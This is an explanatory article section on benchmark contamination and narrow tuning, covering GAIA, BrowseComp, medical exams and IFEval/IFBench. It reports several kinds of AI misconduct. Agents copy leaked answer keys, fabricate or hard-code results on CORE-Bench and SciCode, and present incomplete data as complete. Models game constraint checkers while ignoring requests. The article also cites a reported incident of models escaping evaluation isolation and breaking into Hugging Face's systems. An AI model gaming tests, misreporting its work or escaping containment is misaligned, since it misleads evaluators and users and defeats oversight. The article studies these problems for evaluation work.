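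The 100% figure for MBPP is less alarming than it sounds. For example, one exercise asks for a function that flattens a nested list, and its duplicate is another function that does the same thing. Almost any large collection of Python code contains such a function, and reading code like this is part of learning to program.

Training on duplicates of test questions may raise a score without improving the wider skill. Spiesberger and colleagues trained Olmo 3 on duplicates of half the puzzles in MuSR, a reasoning test. Its accuracy on the other half rose from 66% to between 86% and 88%, while its score on a related test of detective stories hardly changed. This suggests that the model had learned how MuSR puzzles work rather than how to reason better. The detective test was a weak check, though, because the model scored 28% on it and random guessing would have scored about 24%.

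In a more realistic experiment, the researchers mixed four duplicates of each of 125 MuSR puzzles into a set of 10,000 training examples. Three models trained on this mixture scored 10 to 11 points higher on the unseen puzzles than the same models trained on clean data. A modest number of paraphrases can therefore raise a score noticeably, but this gain is not an estimate for a typical benchmark. The rate of four duplicates per puzzle in 10,000 examples came from MBPP, and the search found no natural duplicates of MuSR. Duplicates also made up 5% of the mixture, because all 125 puzzles were duplicated at once.

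Researchers have run similar checks for GAIA. *WebAggregator* (2025), a project that trains web agents, compared 100,000 random pairs of one training question and one GAIA question and found negligible similarity. But random pairs are a poor way to find copies. If a training set had 10,000 questions, including a copy of each of GAIA's 165 public ones, only about ten of the 100,000 pairs would match, too few to show up in an overall comparison.

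### Writing a matching test

Researchers who cannot see the training data can write a new test that closely resembles the old one, then look for models that do worse on it. Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024), in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, did this for GSM8k, a public set of school arithmetic problems from 2021. Human annotators wrote 1,205 new problems, called GSM1k, without help from language models. The two sets were hard to tell apart. People asked to pick the one new problem out of five succeeded 22% of the time, compared with the 20% expected from guessing. In 15 minutes, people solved an average of 4.4 new problems or 4.1 old ones.

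The worst-affected models' accuracy was about 8% lower on the new problems than on GSM8k, while the leading models of the time did about equally well on both. Models with larger gaps also tended to assign a higher probability to the text of GSM8k, which suggests that they had memorised some of it, but the rank correlation was only 0.36. One of the models with the largest gaps assigned the text a fairly low probability. The Llemma models, whose public training data contains a few GSM8k problems, had almost no gap.

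If a model scores lower on new problems than on comparable old ones, its old score is too high, but the gap doesn't show why. Zhang and colleagues suspect that some developers trained on problems similar to those in GSM8k or released whichever version of a model scored best on it. A strong model that does equally well on both sets may still have memorised the old problems. In that case its old score is about right, so the contamination does little harm.

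### Getting the model to give itself away

Testers can also look for signs of memorisation in the model's behaviour. They can supply the first half of a question and see whether the model completes it word for word, but a model can often predict the rest of a question it hasn't seen. Another test checks whether a model finds the questions more probable in their published order than in a shuffled one. This requires access to the model's probabilities, which companies often don't release, and it only works if the training data preserved the published order.

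*Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) describes a stricter test for base models, which have not yet had the training that turns them into assistants. The researchers gave four such models a few solved examples and one question, then let them keep writing. After answering, Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base wrote out other test questions in order, with the official answers, although none of them had been in its input. It reproduced 96% of HumanEval, a programming test, and 85% of OpenBookQA, a science quiz. In one case it copied the misspelling "examble". A DeepSeek model reproduced 9% of HumanEval and 0% of OpenBookQA.

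The researchers then recalculated each model's scores, counting every reproduced item as wrong. ERNIE's average over 20 benchmarks fell from 85.2% to 68.6%, which moved it from first to last of the four models, while DeepSeek's fell by only 1.5 points. The true inflation in ERNIE's average could be smaller or larger than 16.6 points. The correction cut ERNIE's HumanEval score from 100% to 3.7%, but the model could surely have solved many of those problems without having seen them. The method also misses anything a model memorised without reproducing it exactly.

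Finished assistants rarely continue a test in this way, but they can show in other ways that they remember it. The same researchers gave the agent model Kimi K3.1 Pro 63 computer tasks with hidden grading rules. According to an automatic judge, on nine of the tasks the model stated a rule that appeared neither in its instructions nor in anything it had read during the task. Its predecessor did so on one task.

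### Five types, five safeguards

Each of these methods covers some kinds of exposure and misses others. Angulo and colleagues therefore sort contamination by the safeguard that it defeats:

| Type | What reaches the model | Main safeguards | In GAIA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | The question or answer, in any form | Keeping the test private; removing copies from training data | Questions available to anyone who signs up; answers public for the validation set only |
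| Derivative | The source behind the question | Controlling sources; questions that combine several | Sources include Wikipedia and arXiv, though many questions combine them |
| Temporal | An outcome that became known later | Questions still unresolved when training ended | Matters little, as GAIA asks for facts rather than forecasts |
| Distributional | The pattern that the questions follow | Changing names and numbers; generating new questions | Public questions show the pattern |
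| Acquired | The answer, during the test itself | Isolating the system; reading its transcripts | Most questions require web access |

The taxonomy's main point is that a private test set prevents only direct contamination. Even if a benchmark is never released, a model could have been trained on every article behind its questions. Angulo and colleagues distinguish the first two types by whether keeping the benchmark private would have prevented the exposure. Training on a paraphrase of a test question counts as direct contamination because keeping the benchmark private would have prevented it.

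They also propose that anyone who publishes a score should state whether each of the five types of contamination was controlled for. "Unknown" is a permitted answer, because outsiders usually can't inspect a company's training data. This would improve on current practice. Of the 38 model reports, benchmark papers and outside evaluations they examined, only 5% fully described their controls against direct contamination, and none addressed all five types. But the categories are not yet easy to apply. Two independent readers often disagreed about what a document had reported, and their agreement beyond chance ranged from 0.00 to 0.35 on a scale where 1 is perfect.

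### LiveBrowseComp: searching or confirming?

Remembered facts matter most on tests of search ability. *LiveBrowseComp*, a study and benchmark from May 2026, examined whether search agents find answers on the web or mainly use it to confirm what they already know. It began with three experiments on existing tests.

In the first, they took away all tools and gave six models four attempts at each question in four benchmarks: GAIA, BrowseComp (a set of hard-to-find facts), its Chinese counterpart BrowseComp-ZH, and Humanity's Last Exam. Counting a question as solved if any attempt was right, the scores ranged from 20.4% to 62.0%, so every model solved at least a fifth of the GAIA questions without looking anything up. In 2023, GPT-4 without tools scored about 4% in a single attempt. The increase shows that GAIA now tests searching less than it did, but not that anyone trained on it, because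 the extra attempts help and newer models know more and reason better.

The second experiment used BrowseComp questions with a fixed collection of documents. The researchers removed every document that supported a correct answer and let the models search the rest. The models averaged 6.2%, compared with 26.1% without search. MiniMax M2.5 fell from 44.5% to 8.0%. The researchers conclude that agents guess first and search for confirmation, then struggle when they don't find any. But the prompts may explain part of the drop. Without tools, the models were instructed to make their best guess, whereas most were instructed to avoid unsupported speculation in the standard search prompt, so it was sensible for them to drop a guess they couldn't confirm.

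The third experiment traced where the agents' search terms came from. More than half of the queries relied on information that first appeared in the model's own reasoning, not in search results. When a search returned supporting evidence, the agents used it within the next three rounds less than a third of the time.

The researchers then wrote a new benchmark, also called LiveBrowseComp, that models could not answer from memory. Each of its 335 questions depends on a fact published in the previous 90 days, such as the details of an obscure film, a software flaw or an earthquake. They left out widely reported events, and they dropped any question that one of three testers could solve within half an hour. Without tools, every model scored below 2%. With tools, the average scores over four attempts, in per cent, were:

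| Model | BrowseComp | LiveBrowseComp | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.4 | 72.1 | 43.2 | 28.9 |
| Seed 2.0 | 77.3 | 41.5 | 35.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 69.3 | 41.4 | 27.9 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 67.0 | 40.0 | 27.0 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 61.4 | 38.3 | 23.1 |
| DeepSeek v3.2 | 51.4 | 37.6 | 13.8 |
| GLM 5.1 | 68.0 | 33.9 | 34.1 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 62.4 | 31.7 | 30.7 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 60.6 | 30.5 | 30.1 |
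| GLM 5.0 | 59.0 | 28.5 | 30.5 |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 60.4 | 28.0 | 32.4 |

The paper's summary gives the drop as 25 to 40 points, but in these scores it ranges from 14 to 36, with an average of 29. People did about equally well on both tests, solving 30% of the BrowseComp questions and 31% of the new ones, so the new questions don't seem inherently harder. This is good evidence that remembered facts raise BrowseComp scores a great deal. Some of the drop may instead come from the search service that all the agents used, which may not cover obscure recent pages well.

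The evidence is weaker for the claim that older rankings "no longer reliably predict performance". The rank correlation between BrowseComp and LiveBrowseComp was 0.74, compared with 0.87 between BrowseComp and its Chinese counterpart. Most of that difference comes from DeepSeek v3.2, which ranked last of eleven models on BrowseComp and sixth on LiveBrowseComp. Without it, the scores in the table have a rank correlation of about 0.92. Memory seems to have raised all the models' scores without greatly changing their order.

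LiveBrowseComp's advantage is also temporary. Its facts were new in spring 2026, and later models may have read about them in training.

### How inflated could a GAIA score be?

Hugging Face asks people not to train on GAIA's public validation questions, but it has no way of knowing whether developers of closed models comply. It closed the validation leaderboard with only the explanation "no longer informative", which could refer to contamination, to developers adjusting their systems to the public questions, or to scores clustering near the top.

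Researchers still use the validation set because they can grade it themselves. *Agent KB* (2025), a paper on sharing experience between agents, gives this reason and adds that most earlier work did the same. Developers can rarely rule out contamination in every part of a system. *Where Does Agent Reliability Come From?* (Dastidar, 2026) reports a validation score of 75.2% for a company's own product and states that the product's small specialist models were not trained on benchmark items. But the product also relies on large models from Anthropic and OpenAI, whose training data the company doesn't control.

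One way to detect inflation is to compare a system's validation and test scores. *NitiBench+* (2026), a Thai legal benchmark, treats a validation score far above the test score as a sign that a model has seen the validation questions. GAIA suits this comparison fairly well because its two sets have almost the same mix of difficulty levels. But at scores around 75%, the gap would have to exceed about 8 points to rule out chance. A larger gap could also come from developers adjusting their scaffolds to the public questions.

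*Agent Behavior as Code* (Qi, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to a matching test for GAIA, with 378 slightly altered versions of validation questions. An agent running Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 76.4% on the originals and 59.5% on the altered versions, a drop of 17 points. The drop is unlikely to be due to chance, but errors in the new answer key are a plausible explanation. Another AI system produced the key, with only some human checking, and if 22% of its answers were wrong, that could account for the whole drop.

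The mistakes in GAIA's answer key provide an easier way to test for contamination. The independent audit corrected the answers to nine questions. If a system keeps giving the old, wrong answers, it may well have memorised them, just as ERNIE copied a misspelling. A tester would first have to check that no old web page still supports the wrong answer.

None of this shows reliably how much contamination inflates GAIA scores, but the tool-free experiment suggests a limit to what memorization alone can explain. Without tools, no model scored above 62% on any of the four benchmarks, even with four attempts per question, whereas the top GAIA entry scored 93%. That entry used models such as GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, which are older than the ones in the experiment and have probably memorized less. At least 30 points of its score therefore seem to depend on what the system did during the test, although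 that could include finding GAIA's answers online.

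## Contamination during the test: answers found on the open web

An agent that takes GAIA can search the web, which contains material about GAIA. Search-time contamination occurs when an agent comes across a benchmark's own material during the test, such as its dataset page, a paper that quotes one of the questions, or a copy of the answer key.

In a closed test, a model has only the question and what it learned in training. An agent can also type the question into a search engine, and search engines favour pages that contain the same words. If someone has posted the question online, that page may rank above the register or catalogue where the question's writer found the answer. The original GAIA paper prints a question about a clinical trial in acne patients, along with the answer, so an agent searching for details of the trial could land on the paper instead, even if it wasn't looking for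 the benchmark.

Keeping test questions out of the training data doesn't prevent this contamination, because the agent finds the answers online during the test. Even a model trained before the benchmark existed can open a page that contains them. Marker strings don't prevent it either, since they don't hide pages from search engines. In *Search-Time Data Contamination*, Han, Mankikar and colleagues (2025) found that some people removed the markers when they reposted Humanity's Last Exam and GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. Like GAIA, both benchmarks require users to sign up on Hugging Face, but anyone who signs up can post an open copy.

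The same agent may find a leaked answer in one run and miss it in the next, depending on its search terms and the results it gets. Angulo and colleagues therefore argue that evaluators must report this kind of contamination with each score, since a benchmark's creators cannot rule it out in advance.

### Three levels of exposure

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents*, divide exposure into three levels. Suppose a benchmark asks how many lanterns the Harrow Point lighthouse museum listed in its 2016 catalogue, and the answer is 47. (The museum and the question are invented.)

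- Benchmark metadata: the agent searches for the catalogue, and the results include a dataset page with "assistant-benchmark" in its address. The agent has not opened the page.
- Question context: the agent opens a blog post that quotes the lantern question as an example of what AI systems find hard. The post doesn't give the answer.
- Explicit answer: the agent opens a forum post that quotes the question and adds "Answer: 47".

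To detect benchmark metadata, the researchers compared the URLs in the search results with a list of patterns. For question context, they measured the longest run of text that a page shared with the question. A language model then classified whether the page gave the exact question together with its answer. Human checks on two of the benchmarks found that about 95% and 100% of the leaks the model reported were real. On the benchmark where the checkers also looked for missed leaks, the model had found 83% of the leaks.

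A match at the metadata level is a much less reliable sign of contamination. The patterns include all of GitHub and words such as "test", "quiz" and "question", so an ordinary page about blood tests could trigger one. Wang and colleagues interpret a match as a sign that the agent is looking for the benchmark rather than for medical knowledge, but a search result is weak evidence of what the agent was looking for.

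Question context is also a hard category to apply to GAIA, where the task is usually to find the article from which the question was written. Wang and colleagues count such an article as question context because it can let the agent skip some of the reasoning that a medical exam is meant to test.

### How often agents find the answers

Han and colleagues made the first measurements in May and June 2025, with three search agents from Perplexity. They counted a question as contaminated if the agent retrieved a Hugging Face page whose address contained the benchmark's name. This happened on about 3.4% of the questions in Humanity's Last Exam, 1.0% to 1.2% in SimpleQA (a set of short factual questions) and 1.9% to 4.2% in GPQA.

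Agents scored higher on the contaminated questions in Humanity's Last Exam than on the others, but those questions might have been easier. To check, the researchers blocked Hugging Face and reran the contaminated questions. Accuracy fell by about 15%, which is good evidence that the agents had been using the leaked answers. In one log, an agent compared its own answer with the one in a reposted dataset and switched to the dataset's.

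The effect on the overall score was small, because a 15-point drop on about 3.4% of the questions lowers the total by half a point. However, this method could only detect copies on Hugging Face. Agents from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI almost never retrieved a Hugging Face page, possibly because their search tools couldn't read the site's dataset previews. The contamination rate therefore depends on the search tool as well as the benchmark.

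Wang and colleagues looked for leaks anywhere on the web. They used six medical benchmarks with 6,803 questions, because medical exam questions circulate widely on revision sites and forums. They did most of the work with Tongyi Deep Research, an open agent from Alibaba whose searches and reasoning are fully visible. The next table gives the share of questions on which each level occurred at least once, followed by the agent's accuracy, all in per cent. One question can count towards several levels.

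| Benchmark | Questions | Benchmark metadata | Question context | Explicit answer | Accuracy without search | Accuracy with search |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedMCQA | 2,089 | 74.5 | 14.3 | 24.3 | 72.5 | 87.3 |
| MMLU (medical) | 544 | 29.8 | 2.9 | 7.7 | 92.0 | 94.9 |
| Medbullets | 298 | 31.9 | 4.0 | 3.0 | 73.2 | 76.2 |
| MedQA | 1,273 | 31.5 | 2.1 | 2.7 | 89.0 | 91.3 |
| HLE-149 | 149 | 48.3 | 3.4 | 2.0 | 15.4 | 24.8 |
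| MedXpertQA | 2,450 | 40.6 | below 0.1 | 0.9 | 28.5 | 40.6 |

(HLE-149 is a checked set of biology and chemistry questions from Humanity's Last Exam.)

The agent found explicit answers to 618 questions (9% of the total), 507 of them in MedMCQA. The number of websites that repost a benchmark's questions probably affects leakage more than the benchmark's age does. MedMCQA comes from Indian medical entrance exams, which have a large market for revision material. Wang and colleagues suggest that older benchmarks leak more because they have been online longer, but MedQA, the oldest of the six, has about the same rate as the much newer Medbullets.

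### How much the leaks add

Wang and colleagues write that contamination can raise scores on HLE-149 by up to 4%. This figure matches the gap between the agent's score on all 149 questions (24.8%) and its score on the 77 with no benchmark metadata in the search results (20.8%). The gap is weak evidence of inflation because the lower score, based on only 77 questions, has a standard error of 4.6 points, and the two groups of questions may differ in difficulty. On MedQA and MedMCQA, the same comparison would imply that contamination lowered the agent's score.

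It makes more sense to compare only explicit answers, since those are what an agent can copy. On MedMCQA, the agent correctly answered about 95% of the questions with a leaked answer and 85% of the rest. If the two groups were equally difficult, the leaks raised its overall score by about 2.4 points. The same calculation gives 1.5 points for HLE-149, where only three questions were affected, and less than half a point for each of the other four benchmarks. Search raised the MedMCQA score by almost 15 points, so most of that gain probably came from legitimate research.

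These estimates still assume equal difficulty, and the researchers did not rerun the affected questions with the leaking pages blocked. But the agent's behaviour during its searches also shows that explicit answers matter. On MedQA, its current answer was correct in 8% of cases just before it found a leaked answer and in 90% just after. The 8% figure is artificially low because the researchers counted having no answer yet as wrong. Seeing benchmark metadata did not produce a similar jump on any of the six benchmarks.

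An agent can also see many leaked answers without gaining much from them. Wang and colleagues gave the first 100 MedQA questions to three commercial agents. For 60 of the questions, Google's Gemini Deep Research visited pages containing both the question and its answer. It scored 99% with search, only slightly above its 97% without, because it already knew nearly all the answers. Step Deep Research, a Chinese agent, visited such pages for nine questions and scored 93% with search and 92% without.

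The third agent, Valyu, relies more on curated sources such as PubMed, a database of medical research. It encountered no leaked answers on MedQA. The researchers also tested it on 100 questions from PubMedQA, a benchmark built from PubMed articles. The paper's appendix reports contamination on 65 of them, but its main text gives the figure as 78%. Restricting an agent to curated sources therefore gives little protection if the benchmark comes from the same sources.

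None of these measurements is from GAIA, and a leak rate from a medical exam can't be assumed to apply to it. Annotators wrote new questions for GAIA, so these are less likely than old exam questions to appear all over the web. But GAIA has been public since 2023 and is popular with people who build search agents, who have reasons to discuss and repost it.

### What agents do when they find an answer

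*Holistic Agent Leaderboard* used GPT-5 to check agents' logs for shortcuts against written criteria. The analysis covered 1,634 logs from three benchmarks, including AssistantBench, a set of everyday web tasks such as finding which restaurant still open at 11 p.m. on Wednesdays is nearest to a park.

The team reports eight AssistantBench runs in which an agent found a reference answer on Hugging Face or arXiv. It prints excerpts from three, none of which shows an agent copying the answer straight away. In a restaurant task, Claude 3.7 Sonnet found the question and answer in a dataset, noted that the dataset seemed to be for testing AI systems, and then searched for the restaurant's opening hours to check the answer. GPT-4.1 saw a possible answer to another question in a summary of an arXiv paper, could not confirm it, and submitted a blank answer. In the third excerpt, Claude 3.7 Sonnet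 was looking for files on the dog genome when it found its own question in a dataset. It concluded that this was "a benchmark task, not the actual answer" and kept searching.

The team counts the dog genome run as a found answer, although the agent's notes mention only the question, so the total of eight could be slightly too high. It could also be too low, because the team checked samples of GPT-5's verdicts on other criteria but not on shortcuts, and did not estimate how many cases it had missed.

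The logs also showed agents guessing on AssistantBench, despite instructions not to. Some scored higher by guessing from common patterns than by doing the required search. For example, a big fast-food chain is a decent guess for a restaurant that is open late. One agent needed ten years of snowfall data, found only some of the years and presented the result as complete. Another could not get into a review website and answered from what it called "external knowledge". Like contamination, guessing produces correct answers without the work that the test is meant to measure, but it is a separate problem because no benchmark material reaches the agent. Guessing should be less of a problem on GAIA, where many answers are exact figures or unusual names.

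On CORE-Bench, agents must reproduce published research by running its code. Some agents instead wrote plausible results into the files by hand or took them from the code without running it. On SciCode, a test of scientific programming, agents hard-coded values to pass the automatic checks.

The most serious leak the team found came from a benchmark's official scaffold rather than from an agent. On TAU-bench, a customer-service test, the scaffold gave the model worked examples that included items from the test itself. The final scores alone would not have revealed the problem, and the team had to discard the results of runs with this scaffold that had already cost about $1,000.

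### Has the agent cheated?

In ordinary use, it is reasonable for an assistant to look up an answer that is already online rather than spend time deriving it. Many test prompts don't forbid this either, so "cheating" is a harsh word for an agent that searched for the question and read the top result. The word fits better if the agent ignored an instruction or got around a block.

An agent that uses a leaked answer can have done nothing wrong and still have a misleading score. People use a GAIA score to judge how well a system would handle other questions, most of which have no published answer, and a leaked answer helps only with the test question. In *Glasseek*, a project that trains and tests search agents, Pang, Su and colleagues (2026) take the view that using benchmark material may be acceptable in everyday use but makes the evaluation less valid.

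When people repost a benchmark's answer key, scores go up even though no agent has become better at searching. Real users also ask questions that someone has already answered online, and finding those answers is part of being a good searcher, but the number of a benchmark's answers online depends on its popularity. GAIA's rule against questions with answers already online also suggests that its creators did not want to reward copying.

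Copying an answer key isn't always good research, either. On the nine GAIA questions whose keys the independent audit corrected, an agent that copies the official key gets credit for an answer the audit considers wrong, and an agent that works out the right answer gets none. In the restaurant example, Claude treated the dataset as a lead and looked for a second source, which is what a user would want.

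### Blocked sites, log review and withheld answers

The most direct countermeasure is to block pages that leak answers. For GAIA and other tests, Pang and colleagues used a filter that blocks known benchmark hosts, such as Hugging Face dataset pages and GitHub repositories, and any address containing a benchmark's name. The filter applies the same rules to the agent's search terms and results. They also ran the agent's code in isolation so that it couldn't read answer files on the same computer.

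Blocking a single site is not enough. When Han and colleagues blocked Hugging Face, overall scores on Humanity's Last Exam and SimpleQA fell only a little. In some cases they fell further when the agents could see only pages from before each benchmark's release, which suggests that later pages on other sites had also helped. A date limit removes every later copy, wherever it is, but it relies on search engines to date pages correctly and also removes legitimate pages newer than the test.

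Broader blocks also have drawbacks, especially for GAIA. The *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* found leaked answers on arXiv, but some GAIA questions depend on arXiv papers, so an evaluator can't block the whole site. A simple filter on the name "GAIA" would also hide pages about the Gaia space telescope.

Wang and colleagues prefer to have all agents search the same closed collection of documents. This prevents new leaks and makes comparisons fairer, but it gives up the changing, untidy web that GAIA's creators wanted systems to cope with. Isolation can also fail. OpenAI reports in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) that, in a July 2026 incident, its models escaped their isolation during a cybersecurity evaluation and broke into Hugging Face's systems, and that a primary driver was agents trying to look up solutions online. Telling an agent not to look for answers is weaker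 still, and Angulo and colleagues do not accept it as a control because it depends on the agent obeying.

Reviewing the agent's logs can catch contamination that a filter misses. A program can search everything the agent read for the exact text of a question, and a language model or a person can then check whether the answer was there and whether the agent used it. The evaluator can rerun the affected questions with those pages blocked, as Han and colleagues did, and report both scores. Dropping the questions would be less informative, since they may be easier or harder than the rest.

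This requires access to the agent's logs. Commercial research agents often show only a summary and a list of links, and GAIA's leaderboard makes reasoning logs optional. Published logs can also contain questions and answers that later agents may find. Pang and colleagues list earlier agents' solution records among the sources of leaks they observed. Han and colleagues recommend that developers of open agents release complete logs, but warn that shared logs can spread benchmark data. Giving the logs to an independent reviewer instead of publishing them would avoid most of this conflict.

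Withholding the answers is the easiest protection, and it suits GAIA better than the medical exams, whose answers were on revision sites before anyone made a benchmark from them. An agent can't find an official key to GAIA's test set, but it could find an unofficial one that someone made with a strong system. Neither withholding answers nor any of the other measures deals with flaws in how a benchmark is run and scored. Buntz (2026) reports in *How a Berkeley team broke 8 major AI benchmarks* that an agent built by researchers at UC Berkeley scored about 98% on GAIA without solving any tasks.

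The 93.36% record is on the withheld questions, so search-time contamination could have raised it only through unofficial answers or the few questions that papers have printed in full. Scores on the 165 public questions are more suspect because their official answers can be copied. Each leaked answer that corrects a wrong response adds 0.6 points to a score on the public questions, and four would add more than the gap between first and fifth place on the official leaderboard.

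## Narrow tuning: training for the test's task without its answers

Narrow tuning means training or adjusting a system for the kind of task a benchmark uses, without using the test's questions or answers, so that its score rises more than the wider ability the test is meant to measure. For IFEval, a developer could write 50,000 new prompts with word limits, bans on commas and required keywords, then reward the model whenever a reply passes the automatic checks. For GAIA, a developer could add a last step to the scaffold that strips units from every answer, which does nothing to improve the system's research but avoids errors such as "90 patients", which the scoring program rejects.

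Narrow tuning is harder to detect than contamination. A model that has memorised a test does worse on fresh questions of the same kind, and Zhang and colleagues used this drop to check the scores on GSM8k. A narrowly tuned model does well on fresh questions too, because it has practised that kind. Its weakness shows up only on a related task that needs the same ability but that nobody trained it for.

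### IFBench: the same job with new constraints

In *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following*, Pyatkin, Malik and colleagues (2025) introduced IFBench, a benchmark similar to IFEval. Both add constraints to a request and check them with short programs, but IFBench replaces IFEval's 25 types of constraint with 58 new ones. Some came from language model users, who described constraints they had tried, and the researchers wrote others to cover basic skills such as counting, copying and formatting. One constraint requires two statements for every question in the reply, and another requires each word to start with the next letter of the alphabet.

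The requests come from unreleased conversations in WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots. A model therefore could not have been trained on either the requests or the constraints. People checked that each constraint made sense with its request. The final test has 300 prompts with one or two constraints each.

Leading models of the time, including GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored below 50% on IFBench. *STAIF* (2026), a paper on training models to follow complex instructions, reports that under strict prompt-level scoring, GPT-4.1 scored 87.8% on IFEval and 38.7% on IFBench, while DeepSeek-v3.2 scored 86.4% and 39.7%.

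Pyatkin and colleagues conclude that most models "strongly overfit" to IFEval's constraints. They have some direct evidence that developers train for them. For example, Nvidia's technical report on Nemotron-4 340B describes making training data by combining artificial requests with IFEval's own list of constraint types. But the researchers also chose IFBench's constraints for their difficulty, and keeping a two-to-one ratio of statements to questions is harder than writing at least 300 words. A model that had trained for neither test would probably still do worse on IFBench. GPT-4.1's 49-point gap between the tests therefore combines narrow tuning with extra difficulty, and the two scores alone aren't enough to work out how much each contributes.

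### What changes when a model practises constraints

The same team's training experiments are more informative, because they change one thing at a time. The researchers used reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a program checks the model's replies and training makes the ones that pass more likely. They took requests from a public training set, added constraints from IFEval or from IFTrain, a new list of 29, and filtered out contradictory combinations. None of the 29 appears in IFBench. Most experiments used 60,000 to 100,000 prompts, with 16 sample replies to each.

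The reward for a reply to a prompt with *n* constraints is

reward = Σ (check*ᵢ* × multiplier*ᵢ* × weight*ᵢ*), summed over the constraints *i* = 1 to *n*.

The check is 1 if the reply meets the constraint and 0 otherwise. The multiplier and weight set how much that constraint counts. If both are always 1, a reply that meets two of three constraints earns 2. The formula does not measure whether the reply answers the request.

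In one experiment, the researchers trained models on all 29 IFTrain constraint types plus 5, 10, 15, 20 or 25 of IFEval's. IFEval scores were highest with all 25, while IFBench scores depended much less on the number of IFEval types. Training on IFEval's constraint types thus helped mainly on IFEval, as expected from narrow tuning.

A second experiment varied the numbers inside a constraint. For instance, some models trained on limits of 20 to 40 sentences, while the test used limits of 1 to 20. These models consistently scored lower on IFEval than models trained on the test's own range. Models trained on a wider range that included the test's did as well as those trained on the test's range alone, and often better. Even a skill as simple as keeping to a sentence limit seems to be learned partly around particular numbers, and variety in training reduces the problem.

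Models trained on prompts with up to five or six constraints also did better on both IFEval and IFBench than models trained on prompts with up to three, even though IFEval prompts have at most three constraints and IFBench prompts at most two.

Removing all length or all keyword constraints from training lowered IFEval scores the most, while removing all format or all capitalisation constraints hardly changed them. The starting model already met 94% of IFEval's format constraints, compared with 69% of its length constraints, so it had less to learn about format. The small changes could also mean that format and capitalisation skills carry over from other training.

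The researchers also compared reinforcement learning with a method that trains a model on pairs of good and bad replies to the same prompts. Starting from the same checkpoint (a saved stage of a model's training), reinforcement learning scored 89.7% on IFEval and the other method scored 79.7%, but on IFBench reinforcement learning led by only 1.3 points.

### How far the gains carry over

The main model in these experiments is a version of Tülu 3, an open model with 8 billion parameters. The table compares the starting checkpoint, the final Tülu 3 release, and the model after training on constraints. AlpacaEval 2 uses a language model to judge replies to ordinary requests, and MMLU is a multiple-choice test of knowledge.

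| | IFEval | IFBench | AlpacaEval 2 | GSM8k | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting checkpoint | 81.1 | 25.5 | 33.5 | 84.3 | 68.7 |
| Released Tülu 3 | 82.4 | 28.9 | 34.5 | 87.6 | 68.2 |
| After constraint training | 92.2 | 44.6 | 21.3 | 83.2 | 66.4 |

The paper's text reports an improvement from 82.4 to 92.2 on IFEval and from 28.9 to 45.9 on IFBench. The starting scores are those of the released model, not the checkpoint from which training started. The 45.9 appears to be a mistake, since the paper's tables give 44.6 for this model and 45.9 for one based on Qwen2.5.

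The model gained 11 points on IFEval and 19 on IFBench from its starting scores, although it had never trained on IFBench's constraints. This is real transfer, but it is less broad than it looks, because the same team wrote IFTrain and IFBench and designed the training constraints to teach skills that models lacked, such as copying and counting. Meanwhile, the model's score on AlpacaEval 2, which tests the everyday requests people bring to an assistant, fell by 12 points, more than a third of its original value.

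The Qwen2.5 7B base model is a more extreme case. It had no training as an assistant before it was trained to follow constraints. Afterwards it scored 53.7% on IFBench, well above GPT-4.1, but 1.1% on AlpacaEval 2 and 15.3% on school arithmetic. A model can therefore get a leading score on IFBench while being almost useless as an assistant. Pyatkin and colleagues attribute the low scores to the model's lack of earlier training, so those scores aren't evidence that constraint training did damage.

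Li, Sun and colleagues (2026) provide a cleaner but small comparison in *Cross-Relational Preference Learning for Better LLM Instruction Following*. They generated training data from 433 of IFEval's 541 prompts and tested on the other 108, so the model trained on IFEval's task but not on the test items. The method that scored best on IFEval raised Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct from 71.2% to 90.7% on the held-out prompts and from 26.5% to 32.0% on IFBench, so less than a third of the gain carried over.

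The same training produced nearly the opposite pattern in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which gained 7 points on the held-out IFEval prompts and 14 on IFBench. Llama started from a higher IFEval score and had less room to improve there. With 108 prompts, each IFEval score also has a standard error of around three to four points. Still, the contrast is a good reason not to assume that the gains from training on IFEval's constraints are always limited to those constraints.

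Targeted training can raise a small model's test scores to the level of a much larger model's. In *STAIF*, a tuned 8B version of Tülu matched Google's far larger Gemini 2.5 on IFEval, at 92.0%, and beat it on IFBench, 52.7% to 46.4%. Each figure averages the four ways of scoring. Few people would expect the two models to be equally useful as general assistants.

### Obeying the constraint and failing the request

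IFEval and IFBench check only whether a reply meets its constraints, so a model can do well while neglecting everything else. One example prompt in Pyatkin and colleagues' paper contains a word problem about the best price for potted flowers. It also requires at least 972 words, six highlighted sections, five uses of "interview" and a few other keywords. After training, a model printed the keywords in bold over and over and did not attempt the problem.

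Some constraints conflict with the request they are attached to. A good tiramisu recipe has to repeat words, so a ban on using any word twice forces a trade-off between the quality of the recipe and compliance with the constraint. Pyatkin and colleagues tried to keep impossible combinations out of IFBench. They then had GPT-4.1 rate the replies against the request with the constraint removed. On both IFEval and IFBench, the trained model had better constraint scores than the starting checkpoint but got lower ratings.

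They tried to fix this by adding a second reward, from a model trained to predict which replies people prefer. A reply that met any of its constraints gained an extra 1 if this preference model scored it above 7, and lost 0.5 if not. A reply that met none got no adjustment. With this mixture, AlpacaEval 2 recovered to 31.6, close to the starting 33.5, and IFEval reached 86.1%. The IFBench score was only 30%, though the researchers describe the loss in instruction following as slight. The trained model kept four or five of the 19 points it had gained on unseen constraints. This run lasted 1,100 steps, and longer training might have recovered more.

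The problem persisted as of October 2026. Yoon, Seo and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following*, gave IFBench to current leading models and had three other models rate how well each reply answered its request, on a scale of 1 to 10. Models with higher constraint scores tended to have lower ratings. All the models answered requests without constraints well, but adding a constraint lowered their ratings, and the decline was largest for the models that obeyed constraints most often. In one case, DeepSeek V4 Pro gave a full explanation that rated 9.33, but when the prompt also required exactly five numbers, it replied only "No. 0 1 2 3 4," which IFBench counts as a success.

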